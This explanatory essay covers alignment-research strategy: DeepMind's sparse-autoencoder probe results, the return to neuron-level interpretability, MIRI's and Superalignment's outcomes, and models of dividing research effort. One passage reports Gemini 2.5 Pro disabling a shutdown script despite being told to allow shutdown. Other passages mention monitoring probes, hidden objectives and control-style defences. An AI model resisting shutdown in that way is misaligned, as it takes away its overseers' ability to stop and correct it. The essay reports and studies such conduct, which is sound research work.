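The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. This score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probes did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

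One reason was that the SAEs lost information. When the team trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. While preparing the data, the team noticed that an SAE feature that detected question marks was among the most useful, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed clues like this, which also stopped the linear probe from relying on them. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also detect such flaws.

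### Why the team stopped

The team found these results disheartening, but did not think they were enough by themselves to justify a change of direction. Other studies had reached similar conclusions. Kantamneni and colleagues tried probes on a wide range of datasets and found that SAEs rarely did better than simple alternatives. Farrell and colleagues had used SAEs for unlearning, to make a model forget dangerous biological knowledge. Their method could suppress the knowledge, but its side effects were at least as large as those of an existing technique. Another group got poor results when it used SAEs to steer models' behaviour.

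Several weak results together can justify a decision that one alone cannot. For illustration, suppose a broadly useful method beats simple alternatives on 40% of tasks, and a method that isn't broadly useful does so on 10%. Someone who starts 50% confident that SAEs are broadly useful should be 40% confident after one failure and about 16% confident after four independent failures.

The real failures were not fully independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues. The studies also tested similar SAEs, so a single flaw in how people then trained SAEs might explain several of the failures. The DeepMind team could not tell how fundamental the problem was. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of concepts, and then even a perfect SAE would do badly on this test. Alternatively, the SAEs might have failed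 to learn the right concepts, which better training could fix.

In March 2025 the team voluntarily made SAEs a lower priority. It kept them as a tool and said what might lead it to return to the research, such as significant progress on their main flaws. It also suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

By December 2025 the team had dropped full reverse-engineering too, and it now tries the simplest method first. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, so they did not need to look inside the model.

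The team concedes that more ambitious goals might still be achievable with enough time and investment. It also thinks SAEs are good at finding things nobody knew to look for, such as a hidden objective. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team thinks they usually do better by collecting examples and using a simpler method.

### Was the outcome foreseeable?

The team can fairly be criticised for testing usefulness so late. Linear probes were already an old technique in 2024, and the test used fewer than 9,000 prompts, many of them from public collections. The team had SAEs for a capable model in the summer of 2024 and could probably have run a similar test within a few months.

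A much earlier test might have been unfair to a new method, since the first SAEs were worse than later ones. Researchers also disagree about how soon a project needs a proxy task. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which the DeepMind researchers consider unusually successful at exploratory work, uses objective tasks mainly to check its findings at the end, and worries that focusing on them too early would hinder exploration. But DeepMind's team could have chosen a test in early 2024 and set a date for running it, even six months away. This stopping rule would have left the team free to explore until then.

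In a comment under the December post, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of worshipping geniuses. He said he had doubted this kind of interpretability for years and had therefore left it out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, gives his reasons. A leading model's weights take up terabytes. If a person could understand its behaviour from a paragraph, the model probably would not have needed to be so large. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

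The article adds that earlier methods had repeatedly disappointed people. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a model, but a 2020 study found that some of them barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random values. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind group spent months working out how the large model Chinchilla did one task, but the group's explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

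All of this was public before DeepMind's team spent 2024 on SAEs. It was a good reason to expect failure but a weaker reason not to try, since each earlier failure involved a different method and the possible benefit was large. The criticism applies more strongly to the many other groups that took up SAEs before anyone had shown they were useful. Hendrycks also has a personal interest in the question, because he recommends representation engineering, a method he helped develop that studies patterns across many neurons.

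### The people who carried on

Others saw the same results and reached different conclusions. In April 2025, a month after the DeepMind report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work on interpretability. He hoped that within five to ten years researchers would have something like an MRI scan for AI.

Leo Gao, who proposed the idea of a risk budget, defends the original goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that knowing how a network works makes it much easier to figure out what is really going on inside it. Researchers are also getting better at finding circuits, groups of connected parts that together perform a task, and the circuits they find are becoming simpler and more faithful to what the model does. Gao's recent work trains models with relatively few connections, which makes their circuits easier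 to follow.

The Alignment Research Center is searching for mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave, which it hopes to use to detect misalignment. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director calls this "an ambitious bet".

These researchers can accept DeepMind's results without giving up. The tests were about SAEs, and there are other ways to try to understand a network. They still need a way to tell whether their own methods work, and one possibility is to check how faithfully a circuit matches the model, as Gao emphasizes.

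### Back to individual neurons

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular because researchers thought individual neurons were too confusing to study. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped persuade them of this and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, said that this was a mistake. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* re-examines the old evidence for superposition, some of which he had found himself.

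Cammarata had seen the images for the cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times before he asked what single thing it might be detecting. He quickly decided that it was a V shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. The original example of superposition was a circuit in the same model that seemed to spread information about cars across unrelated dog neurons. For the theory to hold, something later in the network must read that information back out, but Cammarata now says nothing does. He knows of no other published circuit that fits the theory.

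InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed almost impossible to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He concludes that the original model had learned badly.

His claims about language models are less certain. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model were interpretable. He now estimates that about 90% of neurons in a newer model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. He calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis.

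The two percentages are not directly comparable, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a better comparison, which uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Cammarata now thinks about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in that model have one main meaning. The model has not changed since 2023, so the difference must come from better tools, a looser definition of "interpretable", or both.

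Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, suspects the definition is part of it. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thinks Cammarata is too generous about what counts as a single meaning, and that the work is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability." He also doubts that understanding neurons one at a time can fully explain a model. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but be part of a dangerous plan when combined with a neuron for socks.

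Other studies support parts of the case for neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a circuit can be described with about as few neurons as SAE features. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used a layer's combined output instead of the activations of its individual neurons.

Cammarata's colleagues then tested whether a model needs most of its neurons at any one time. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a 35-billion-parameter model, leaving some always-active neurons alone. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote descriptions of neurons, which could be used to tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated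 meanings.

Those results came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models in the same family needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons for each word or word fragment as the smallest. Even if every neuron is readable, a person has many more to read in a larger model.

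In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the first of two studies Anthropic published in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of only what activates it. One neuron responded to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but added the name "John" for both. The researchers found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

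The second study came closer to DeepMind's test of SAEs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped auditors find hidden behaviours. They may be easier to read than people thought, but like the SAE features DeepMind tested, they were not the best detectors.

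### What the return to neurons says about abandoned approaches

The field had some good reasons to move away from studying neurons in 2023. Most neurons looked incomprehensible with the tools then available. But researchers generalized about neural networks from a few famous examples, an image model that had trained badly and a very small language model. This evidence could not rule out that the tools or those particular models were at fault. Researchers could have noticed this without knowing what would happen in 2026, and some continued to study neurons throughout.

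A team that abandons an approach should therefore write down what changes would make it worth trying again. For neurons, the list might have included better automated descriptions and larger models. AI agents can now investigate far more neurons than people could in 2023, so it made sense to look again. Wu's model of problems of unknown difficulty also supports returning to old approaches, though for a different reason.

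Returning to neurons was also fairly easy, because anyone with an open model could examine them. An approach that depends on a specialised team or private results can be much harder to revive.

Someone may likewise find a way to fix the flaws that DeepMind identified in SAEs, so the team was wise not to rule out the approach. But the return to neurons is weak evidence about how often such flaws get fixed, since few people write about failed attempts to revive an approach.

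### MIRI's closed research programme

MIRI's bet is harder to judge because MIRI kept most of the work secret. It started several new lines of research in 2017, alongside its published work on agent foundations. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, described them in general terms. One aim was to find a new basis for building AI, instead of the usual way of training neural networks, so that systems would be understandable and possible to align from the start.

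Deep learning was already advancing quickly, and no one had a competitive alternative. MIRI accepted these long odds because it thought ordinary neural networks would be extremely hard to align. It kept results private by default, partly because a discovery about how to build understandable AI might also help people build dangerous AI sooner. It therefore gave up most outside criticism and the publications that might have attracted other researchers to the problem.

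In December 2020, MIRI's Malo Bourgon announced that this research had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus. They had seen slow progress for about three years and did not yet have a new plan. The statement was unusually frank, and MIRI stopped without a funder forcing it to.

Outsiders still cannot tell what failed. The central idea may have been unsound, the problem may have been too hard for a small group, or MIRI may have lacked the right people. MIRI does not appear to have published a full account of what it tried, so another team could spend years repeating the same work.

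MIRI reasonably feared that publishing could do harm, since nobody can take back a dangerous idea once it is public. But it could have told supporters what kind of result it expected within two years without revealing how it hoped to get there, and asked a few trusted outsiders to review the work in confidence. Funders needed this information. In April 2020 MIRI announced its largest grant yet, $7.7 million over two years, recommended by the funder Open Philanthropy. Eight months later its leaders said they had lost hope in their main research programme.

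MIRI then changed its strategy more radically in January 2024, when it said it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and wanted governments to agree to halt the development of more powerful AI. The agent foundations team left later that year to continue independently. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

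MIRI's loss of hope in research was a good reason to look for something else, but it was not evidence that a campaign for a halt would succeed. The campaign was another unproven bet, and MIRI's mathematicians and engineers had no special training for it, so the organisation had to hire different people.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. They planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person and use it to do much of the remaining work. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

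In December 2023, the team published an early result that was encouraging but far from a solution. They used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the much stronger GPT-4, which then performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on a set of language tasks.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to products and that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

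The team could not have foreseen everything that went wrong. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. This left Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, in a difficult position that few people joining that summer could have expected so soon.

The weakness of the pledge was easier to see. OpenAI had published no timetable, and it was unclear how anyone would calculate the 20%. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. If its total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later. A researcher thinking of joining could have asked how much the team would get in the next six months, and who would settle the matter if a product team wanted the same chips.

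Joining may still have been a good decision. Few other employers could offer anything similar, and the researchers were free to leave. Leike moved to Anthropic the same month to work on many of the same problems, so the team's end is almost no evidence about whether its approach was sound.

### What separates the three cases

| | DeepMind's SAEs | MIRI's closed programme | Superalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
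| Reversibility | High: the team kept its tools and moved to related work | Lower: few outsiders could use or continue the work | High for researchers, who could leave; low for the team without OpenAI's computing power |
| Evidence behind the decision to stop | Public comparisons with simpler methods | The leaders' own judgement of slow progress | Mostly unrelated to whether the approach worked |
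| Opportunity cost | Much of 2024, when the team could have studied simpler tools | About three years of its main research effort, and much outside criticism | Less than a year, and the chance to secure firmer support elsewhere |

DeepMind's team lost the least when it changed direction, largely because its members had learned skills useful in other interpretability work. MIRI's researchers could also move to other projects, but they had much less to show a new employer or collaborator. Superalignment's researchers could take their ideas with them, so the approach survived, but the commitment of computing power ended.

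The cases also leave different amounts of evidence for the next team. A team that wants to revive SAEs can repeat DeepMind's test and see whether a new version does better. With MIRI's idea, a team would know only that two people who understood it well lost hope, which is a reason for caution but does not identify a mistake to avoid.

Opportunity cost is the hardest to compare, because nobody knows what the teams would have achieved otherwise. The best clue comes from DeepMind, where a linear probe included only for comparison worked so well that the researchers suggested using such probes to monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour. If they had run the comparison in 2024, they could have started developing these monitors several months sooner.

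## One researcher's choice and the field's division of effort

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from sparse autoencoders, the team suggested that the field had put too much effort into them. An approach can be worth the time of ten people but not of a hundred, so anyone choosing what to work on should consider what others are already doing.

### A hundred researchers and two approaches

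*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) begins with an imaginary day in the history of chemistry. On the morning of 23 April 1787, the evidence favours the old phlogiston theory over Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry by 51% to 49%. At noon Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston in the morning and all switch to the new chemistry in the afternoon. Each chemist has acted sensibly, but the whole community has worked on a theory that was barely ahead. Anyone in charge of the chemists would have wanted some of them to work on the other theory.

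Something like this happened in geology. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having them, even if the arguments against the theory were good at the time.

Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it does not fully explain why du Toit was right to continue. Kitcher points out that someone who works alone and wants only the truth would normally pursue the theory more likely to be true. Pursuing the less likely one makes sense mainly because others are already working on its rival.

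Kitcher's model makes this precise. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches, the favourite and the outsider, and at most one of them is right. With n people working on it, each has this chance of success:

Favourite: 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.05n))

Outsider: 0.1 × (1 − e^(−0.05n))

The numbers are invented. However many people join, the favourite's chance of success never exceeds 30% and the outsider's never exceeds 10%. Each new person adds less to an approach's chance than the one before. Since the approaches can't both be right, the field's chance of success is the sum of their two chances.

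| On the favourite | On the outsider | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 29.8% |
| 90 | 10 | 33.6% |
| 80 | 20 | 35.8% |
| 61 | 39 | 37.2% |
| 50 | 50 | 36.7% |

The hundredth person on the favourite raises its chance by about 0.01 percentage points. The same person could raise the outsider's chance by 0.49 points by being the first to work on it. People should keep moving until the next one would add the same amount on either side. For curves like these, with ceilings p₁ and p₂, N researchers and a rate k, Kitcher gives the best number for the favourite as

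n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k = (5 + ln 3) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 61

Nobody could calculate the best split for a real field, but the table suggests that a rough one is good enough. Moving the first 20 people from the favourite to the outsider produces about four fifths of the possible gain, and an even split does almost as well as the best one. The field loses much more when almost nobody works on the outsider.

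The best division of effort also depends on the size of the field. With fewer than about 22 researchers, everyone should work on the favourite, because each researcher still adds more there than elsewhere. Alignment was once small enough for this to be a serious argument against spreading out.

The model also assumes that researchers recognise a right answer when they find one, which alignment researchers often can't.

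### What credit does

Kitcher then replaces his truth-seekers with people who only want to win a prize. If an approach succeeds, everyone working on it has an equal chance of the prize, so a crowded approach is less attractive. In the example, these researchers settle at 85 on the favourite and 15 on the outsider. Each of them then has about a 0.35% chance of the prize, and nobody gains by switching. The field's chance of success is 34.8%, compared with 29.8% when everyone picks the likelier approach. Kitcher concludes that ambition can partly substitute for a central planner.

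Prize-seeking alone doesn't produce the best division of effort. When researchers are split 85 to 15 between the favourite and the outsider, one more person would add 0.02 points to the favourite's chance of success and 0.23 points to the outsider's. Prize-seekers ignore this difference because they care about their share of an approach's success, not how much they add to it.

Michael Strevens proposed that credit should depend on what each person adds. Fleisher explains that researchers have a reason to leave a crowded project if they earn prestige in proportion to their marginal contribution, the amount by which they raise a project's chance of success. In the example, they would keep switching projects until they reached the 61–39 split.

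Science has a priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this rule allocates researchers efficiently when any later success brings society little extra benefit. That condition reasonably describes finding the structure of a molecule, but it fits alignment less well, because a second method that fails in different ways from the first could make a deployed system considerably safer.

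Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, doubt that the rule works this well even in ordinary science. They argue that credit depends on how news of a discovery spreads through a community, which can put some researchers at a disadvantage. The rule faces a further difficulty in alignment, where people get citations, jobs and grants for an approach years before anyone knows whether it is sound, so credit often follows what colleagues find interesting. Fleisher also notes that people who work for rewards have a reason to seem to contribute without doing so.

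### Keeping minority views alive

A field that starts with a good division of effort can lose it if one discouraging result persuades everyone to abandon an approach. The philosopher Kevin Zollman built computer models of how this happens. The simulated researchers choose between two methods, one of which works 50% of the time and the other 50.1%. In each round, each researcher runs 1,000 trials of the method they think is better, shares the results with the colleagues they are in touch with, and revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A run of bad luck can convince the whole group that the better method is worse, and they then stop testing it and never discover the mistake.

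Zollman found that groups with fewer links between members took longer to agree but were more often right, because one member's misleading result didn't reach everybody. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, describe his historical example, a flawed 1954 study by a gastroenterologist named Palmer that turned researchers against the bacterial theory of ulcers. If fewer people had heard of Palmer's result, some might have kept working on the theory.

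Some philosophers took this to mean that scientists might do better by communicating less. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a much wider range of settings. For a group of six, the advantage of having fewer links fell to about two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at about 53%. It also shrank as researchers collected more data in each round, and the original result did not hold for larger groups. Fewer links helped only when a few researchers with little data were trying to detect a very small difference, and in easier cases they slowed everyone down.

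Rosenstock and colleagues argue that a real community usually can't tell whether it is in one of the hard cases, and that the models are too simple to settle the question. This makes it difficult to say whether alignment is a hard case, though it may look like one because it has few researchers and little decisive data. They think reducing communication is bad advice in general, but they accept Zollman's broader finding that a group does better if it tests several theories for a while before it agrees, because this holds across many different models.

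Wu and O'Connor review mechanisms that, in models, keep several approaches going without hiding results, including stubbornness, mild confirmation bias, distrust between groups, and one group unfairly ignoring another's evidence. Most of these would be impractical or unethical to encourage. Wu and O'Connor prefer having funding bodies coordinate what people work on, supporting scholars whose work others tend to overlook, and requiring companies to share their research.

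The last proposal is relevant to AI laboratories. In one of the models Wu and O'Connor describe, a small group reads everyone else's results but keeps its own private, as industrial scientists often do. The private group ends up with true beliefs more often, because everyone else has less evidence and so spends longer testing poor options, and the private group learns from their failures. An AI company that publishes little could gain from academic alignment research in the same way. The field would then try a wider range of approaches, but academics would bear most of the burden of testing the poor ones.

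In nearly all these models, diversity and anything else that makes a group more likely to reach the right answer also make it slower to agree. Philosophers usually consider the delay worthwhile. But an alignment researcher who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 may not have time for it, and should want the field to test its minority approaches quickly as well as continue working on them.

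### Championing an approach you doubt

Someone still has to work on the outsider, and a career spent on an idea that is probably wrong can be discouraging. Fleisher suggests that such a person adopt an attitude he calls endorsement. People who endorse a theory defend it, reason from it within their field, plan their research around it and stick with it under criticism. They don't have to believe the theory, but they must not know it to be false, and they must be trying to help the field's inquiry as a whole.

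Ellie, Fleisher's entomologist, championed the less likely theory because few others were working on it. That is a reason to think the work will be useful, but it is not evidence that the theory is true. Fleisher does not count every useful consequence as a reason to choose a theory, however. Researchers whose laboratory is near a good sandwich shop may think more clearly because they are less hungry, but no scientific field would accept this as a reason to choose the theory they work on.

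Kitcher considered calling a researcher rational if they choose whatever is best for the community, but dismissed this as solving the problem by redefinition. Fleisher answers that endorsement describes what many good researchers already do. They want to contribute to the search for truth and can do so by taking the less popular side.

Committed opponents can be useful even when one side is wrong. Fleisher cites a study of the dispute over the small human-like skeletons found on the Indonesian island of Flores. Some palaeoanthropologists thought the skeletons belonged to a new species, and others thought they came from modern humans with a hereditary disorder. The disagreement led both sides to look for new evidence and re-examine old evidence, and each side caught mistakes that the other had a motive to overlook.

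Fleisher wants a researcher's endorsement of a theory to survive strong evidence against it, since objections sometimes turn out to be misleading. In his formal version, endorsing a theory makes it more valuable to the researcher, so even a large drop in its probability need not change their mind. That may suit entomology, where someone can advocate a mistaken theory for twenty years without hurting anyone. An alignment researcher with a deadline would do better to agree on a stopping date first and keep to the approach until then.

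### How large organisations spread their bets

In his slides *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, Owen Cotton-Barratt frames the problem as a choice of portfolio. He asks what mix of work the alignment field should want, given how uncertain everyone is about timelines, technology and the most likely cause of a catastrophe. People might try to change some of these uncertain factors. A good target is one that they can affect, that matters to the outcome, and that they know which way to push. The amount of well-directed safety work is a good target by this standard, and AI timelines are a bad one.

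Uncertainties that nobody can change still matter if they affect which work is best. To compare work aimed at two possible futures, Cotton-Barratt uses the formula

Ratio of value = ratio of odds × ratio of leverage

Leverage is how much good the work would do if a given future came about. Suppose there is a 20% chance that powerful AI arrives within five years and an 80% chance that it arrives later, and that an hour of suitable work does six times as much good in the early case. The early case is a quarter as likely, so an hour spent on it has 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 times the expected value of an hour spent on the later case, and the next hour should go to the early case. Its leverage falls as more people work on it. Once its leverage is only four times that of the later case, the two kinds of work are equally valuable.

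Anthropic applied similar reasoning to the difficulty of alignment when it set out its views on AI safety in March 2023, describing three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are already nearly good enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but substantial scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so nobody should build it. The company did not know which scenario was true, and planned a range of work, including interpretability, scalable oversight and tests for dangerous behaviour.

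Cotton-Barratt's formula suggests that the intermediate scenario should get more technical work than its probability alone would justify, because better alignment methods make little difference if the problem is easy and can't solve it if it is impossible. Finding out which scenario is true is useful in all three. Anthropic said that its job in the pessimistic scenario would be to produce evidence of it and raise the alarm. A sceptic could fairly ask whether a company that sells AI would recognise that evidence, and an outside funder might want to pay someone else to look for it.

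Anthropic has since become more specific. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, tied the required safeguards to what its models could do, so the plan depended less on guessing the scenario in advance. In January 2025, its alignment researchers listed problems they wanted others to work on, such as whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and how to use a model safely without trusting it. The list groups these problems by topic, not scenario, so it is more useful for choosing a project than for dividing a budget.

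Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan has two lines of defence. The first is better oversight and more robust training, meant to produce an aligned model. If that fails, monitoring the model and limiting its access should contain the damage. This spreads risk well, because monitoring is most valuable when training has failed. But the plan assumes that developers will keep building AI in roughly the present way and that its abilities will grow without sudden large jumps. If those assumptions are wrong, both defences could fail at once.

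Estimates of how many people work on each area are rough. Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022, and about 500 on policy and other non-technical work. Interpretability was one of the largest technical categories. These figures are more than a year old, and the field is growing fast. It's also hard to tell from a headcount alone how much one more person would add, since 50 people may be too many for a narrow method but too few for an ambitious one.

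### Approaches that fail together

The 65% chance given earlier that at least one of ten long shots is sound applies if their chances are independent. Suppose instead that all ten depend on a single assumption, for example that people can reliably judge AI systems' arguments, and that this assumption has a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and if it is false, they all fail. Each approach still has a 10% chance, but the chance that at least one is sound is only 20%.

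In that field, an eleventh approach with the same assumption would add about 0.01 percentage points, while an approach that does not need the assumption would add 4 points, even with only a 5% chance of being sound. Someone who wants to diversify should therefore list what each approach needs to be true and look for one whose assumptions few others share, since approaches with different names and methods can still depend on the same assumption.

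People who work together tend to make the same assumptions, which makes those assumptions easy to miss. A useful exercise for a team is to imagine that every approach in the field has failed, then look for the single fact that would best explain why.

### Approaches that need a minimum team

Kitcher's first model gives the biggest returns to the first people who join. He also considers approaches that need a critical mass, where one person achieves almost nothing, progress speeds up as the team grows, and then it levels off. Suppose the favourite and the outsider both reach their ceilings with 20 people:

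Chance of success = ceiling × (3x² − 2x³), where x = people ÷ 20

With 100 researchers, the field now has enough people to staff both approaches fully, which would give it a 40% chance of success. But if all 100 start on the favourite, nobody has a selfish reason to leave alone, because moving to the outsider would cut their chance of the prize from 0.30% to 0.07%. If five people move together, each has a 0.31% chance. Others then gain by following, until the field settles at 75 people on the favourite and 25 on the outsider and has its full 40% chance.

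Kitcher concludes that science can benefit from laboratory directors who take their students with them when they change direction. In alignment, a team lead or a funder can also move several people to an approach at once, which a lone researcher can't. If four people each privately think an approach is neglected, they may all be right to stay away from it, but each may be right to join if the other three do. They should talk to one another before any of them decides.

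Moving people between approaches is also harder than it is in the models. *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) examines the practical difficulties of shifting scientists from one method to another, and gives institutions a large role in moving them. A theorist can't become a good interpretability engineer in a week, so it is often easier to steer people who haven't yet specialised.

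### Dividing a person's time

A researcher doesn't have to divide their own time the way the field divides its effort. Even if 61 to 39 is the right split for the field, it comes from different people choosing different approaches, so no one person has to spend three days a week on the favourite and two on the outsider.

Dividing one person's time also wastes some of it. Suppose keeping up with an approach takes one day of a five-day week. Someone who works on one approach has four days left for research. Someone who works on two has three days, or a day and a half for each, and someone who works on three has only two days. If an approach needs long periods of concentration, the loss is probably greater.

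Researchers still have good reasons to divide their time. A pilot may take only a few weeks, and someone who knows two approaches may notice that they share an assumption or could be combined. The easiest way to get these benefits is to work on approaches one after another, or to spend an occasional week on someone else's.

### A funder's version

A funder should judge how the whole field divides its researchers between approaches, rather than how the funder divides its own grants. Suppose 90 researchers already work on the favoured approach and 10 on the less favoured one, and a funder can pay for 20 more.

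| Where the 20 new people go | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 18 to the favourite, 2 to the outsider | 34.4% |
| 12 to the favourite, 8 to the outsider | 35.8% |
| All 20 to the outsider | 37.4% |

The funder does best by putting all its money into the approach it thinks is a third as likely to be right as the other. Its record will probably look poor, since that approach has at most a 10% chance of being right. Funders who have to show successes to a board will be tempted to fund the likelier approach, so the board needs to agree beforehand that it is paying for what the grants add to the field.

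Such a funder may also back very ambitious projects. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) models research as answering questions that lie at different distances from what people already know. Answering a very distant question (a "moonshot") is of little immediate use, but it can still be worthwhile because later researchers can fill in the gap. In the model, this happens when funders are patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive, and researchers will attempt moonshots only if the funder rewards success afterwards, even if it has paid all their costs in advance.

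Short timelines weaken this argument, because later researchers may not have time to fill the gap. But AI systems that do research might fill it quickly, which would strengthen the argument again. Rewarding success is also difficult in alignment, because people may not know for years whether a method is sound. A funder could instead reward results that others can check, such as a proof or a clear demonstration that an approach fails.

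Funders can also pay for tests that individual researchers have little reason to run. Wu and O'Connor describe exploration as a free-rider problem, because everyone learns from tests of unpromising ideas but each researcher would rather someone else did them. A funder can also ask grantees which assumptions they share with other groups, and hire several people at once for an approach that needs a team.

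### A newcomer's version

A newcomer has one career, less information than a funder, and skills that suit some work better than others. Fleisher counts talent, equipment, contacts and even enthusiasm as legitimate reasons to commit to an approach, because they all affect how much a person adds. This resembles comparative advantage in economics, which means doing the work for which you give up the least value elsewhere.

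How much a researcher's skills should affect their choice depends on how well the field has divided its effort. If the split between the favourite and the outsider is 61 to 39, an average person adds the same amount to either, so newcomers should go where they would do the best work. At 85 to 15, an average person adds 11 times as much by joining the outsider, so even someone who would be three times as productive on the favourite should join the outsider if they care only about the field's success.

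Few newcomers know the field's numbers this well, and an approach's popularity is also some evidence of its merit. If 85 people have chosen the favourite, some of them probably had good reasons, but many may have copied one another or gone where the jobs were. The newcomer can ask a few people on each side why they chose it and what they would do with one more colleague. If someone struggles to think of a task for a new person, that is better evidence than any headcount that their approach has little use for another researcher.

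Training is another reason to start on a crowded approach. A newcomer may learn more from a well-supervised year there than from a year working alone on a less popular approach, and many of the skills will carry over. The danger is that they never leave, so it helps to set a date for reconsidering before the first job starts, and to stay in touch with someone who works on the alternative.
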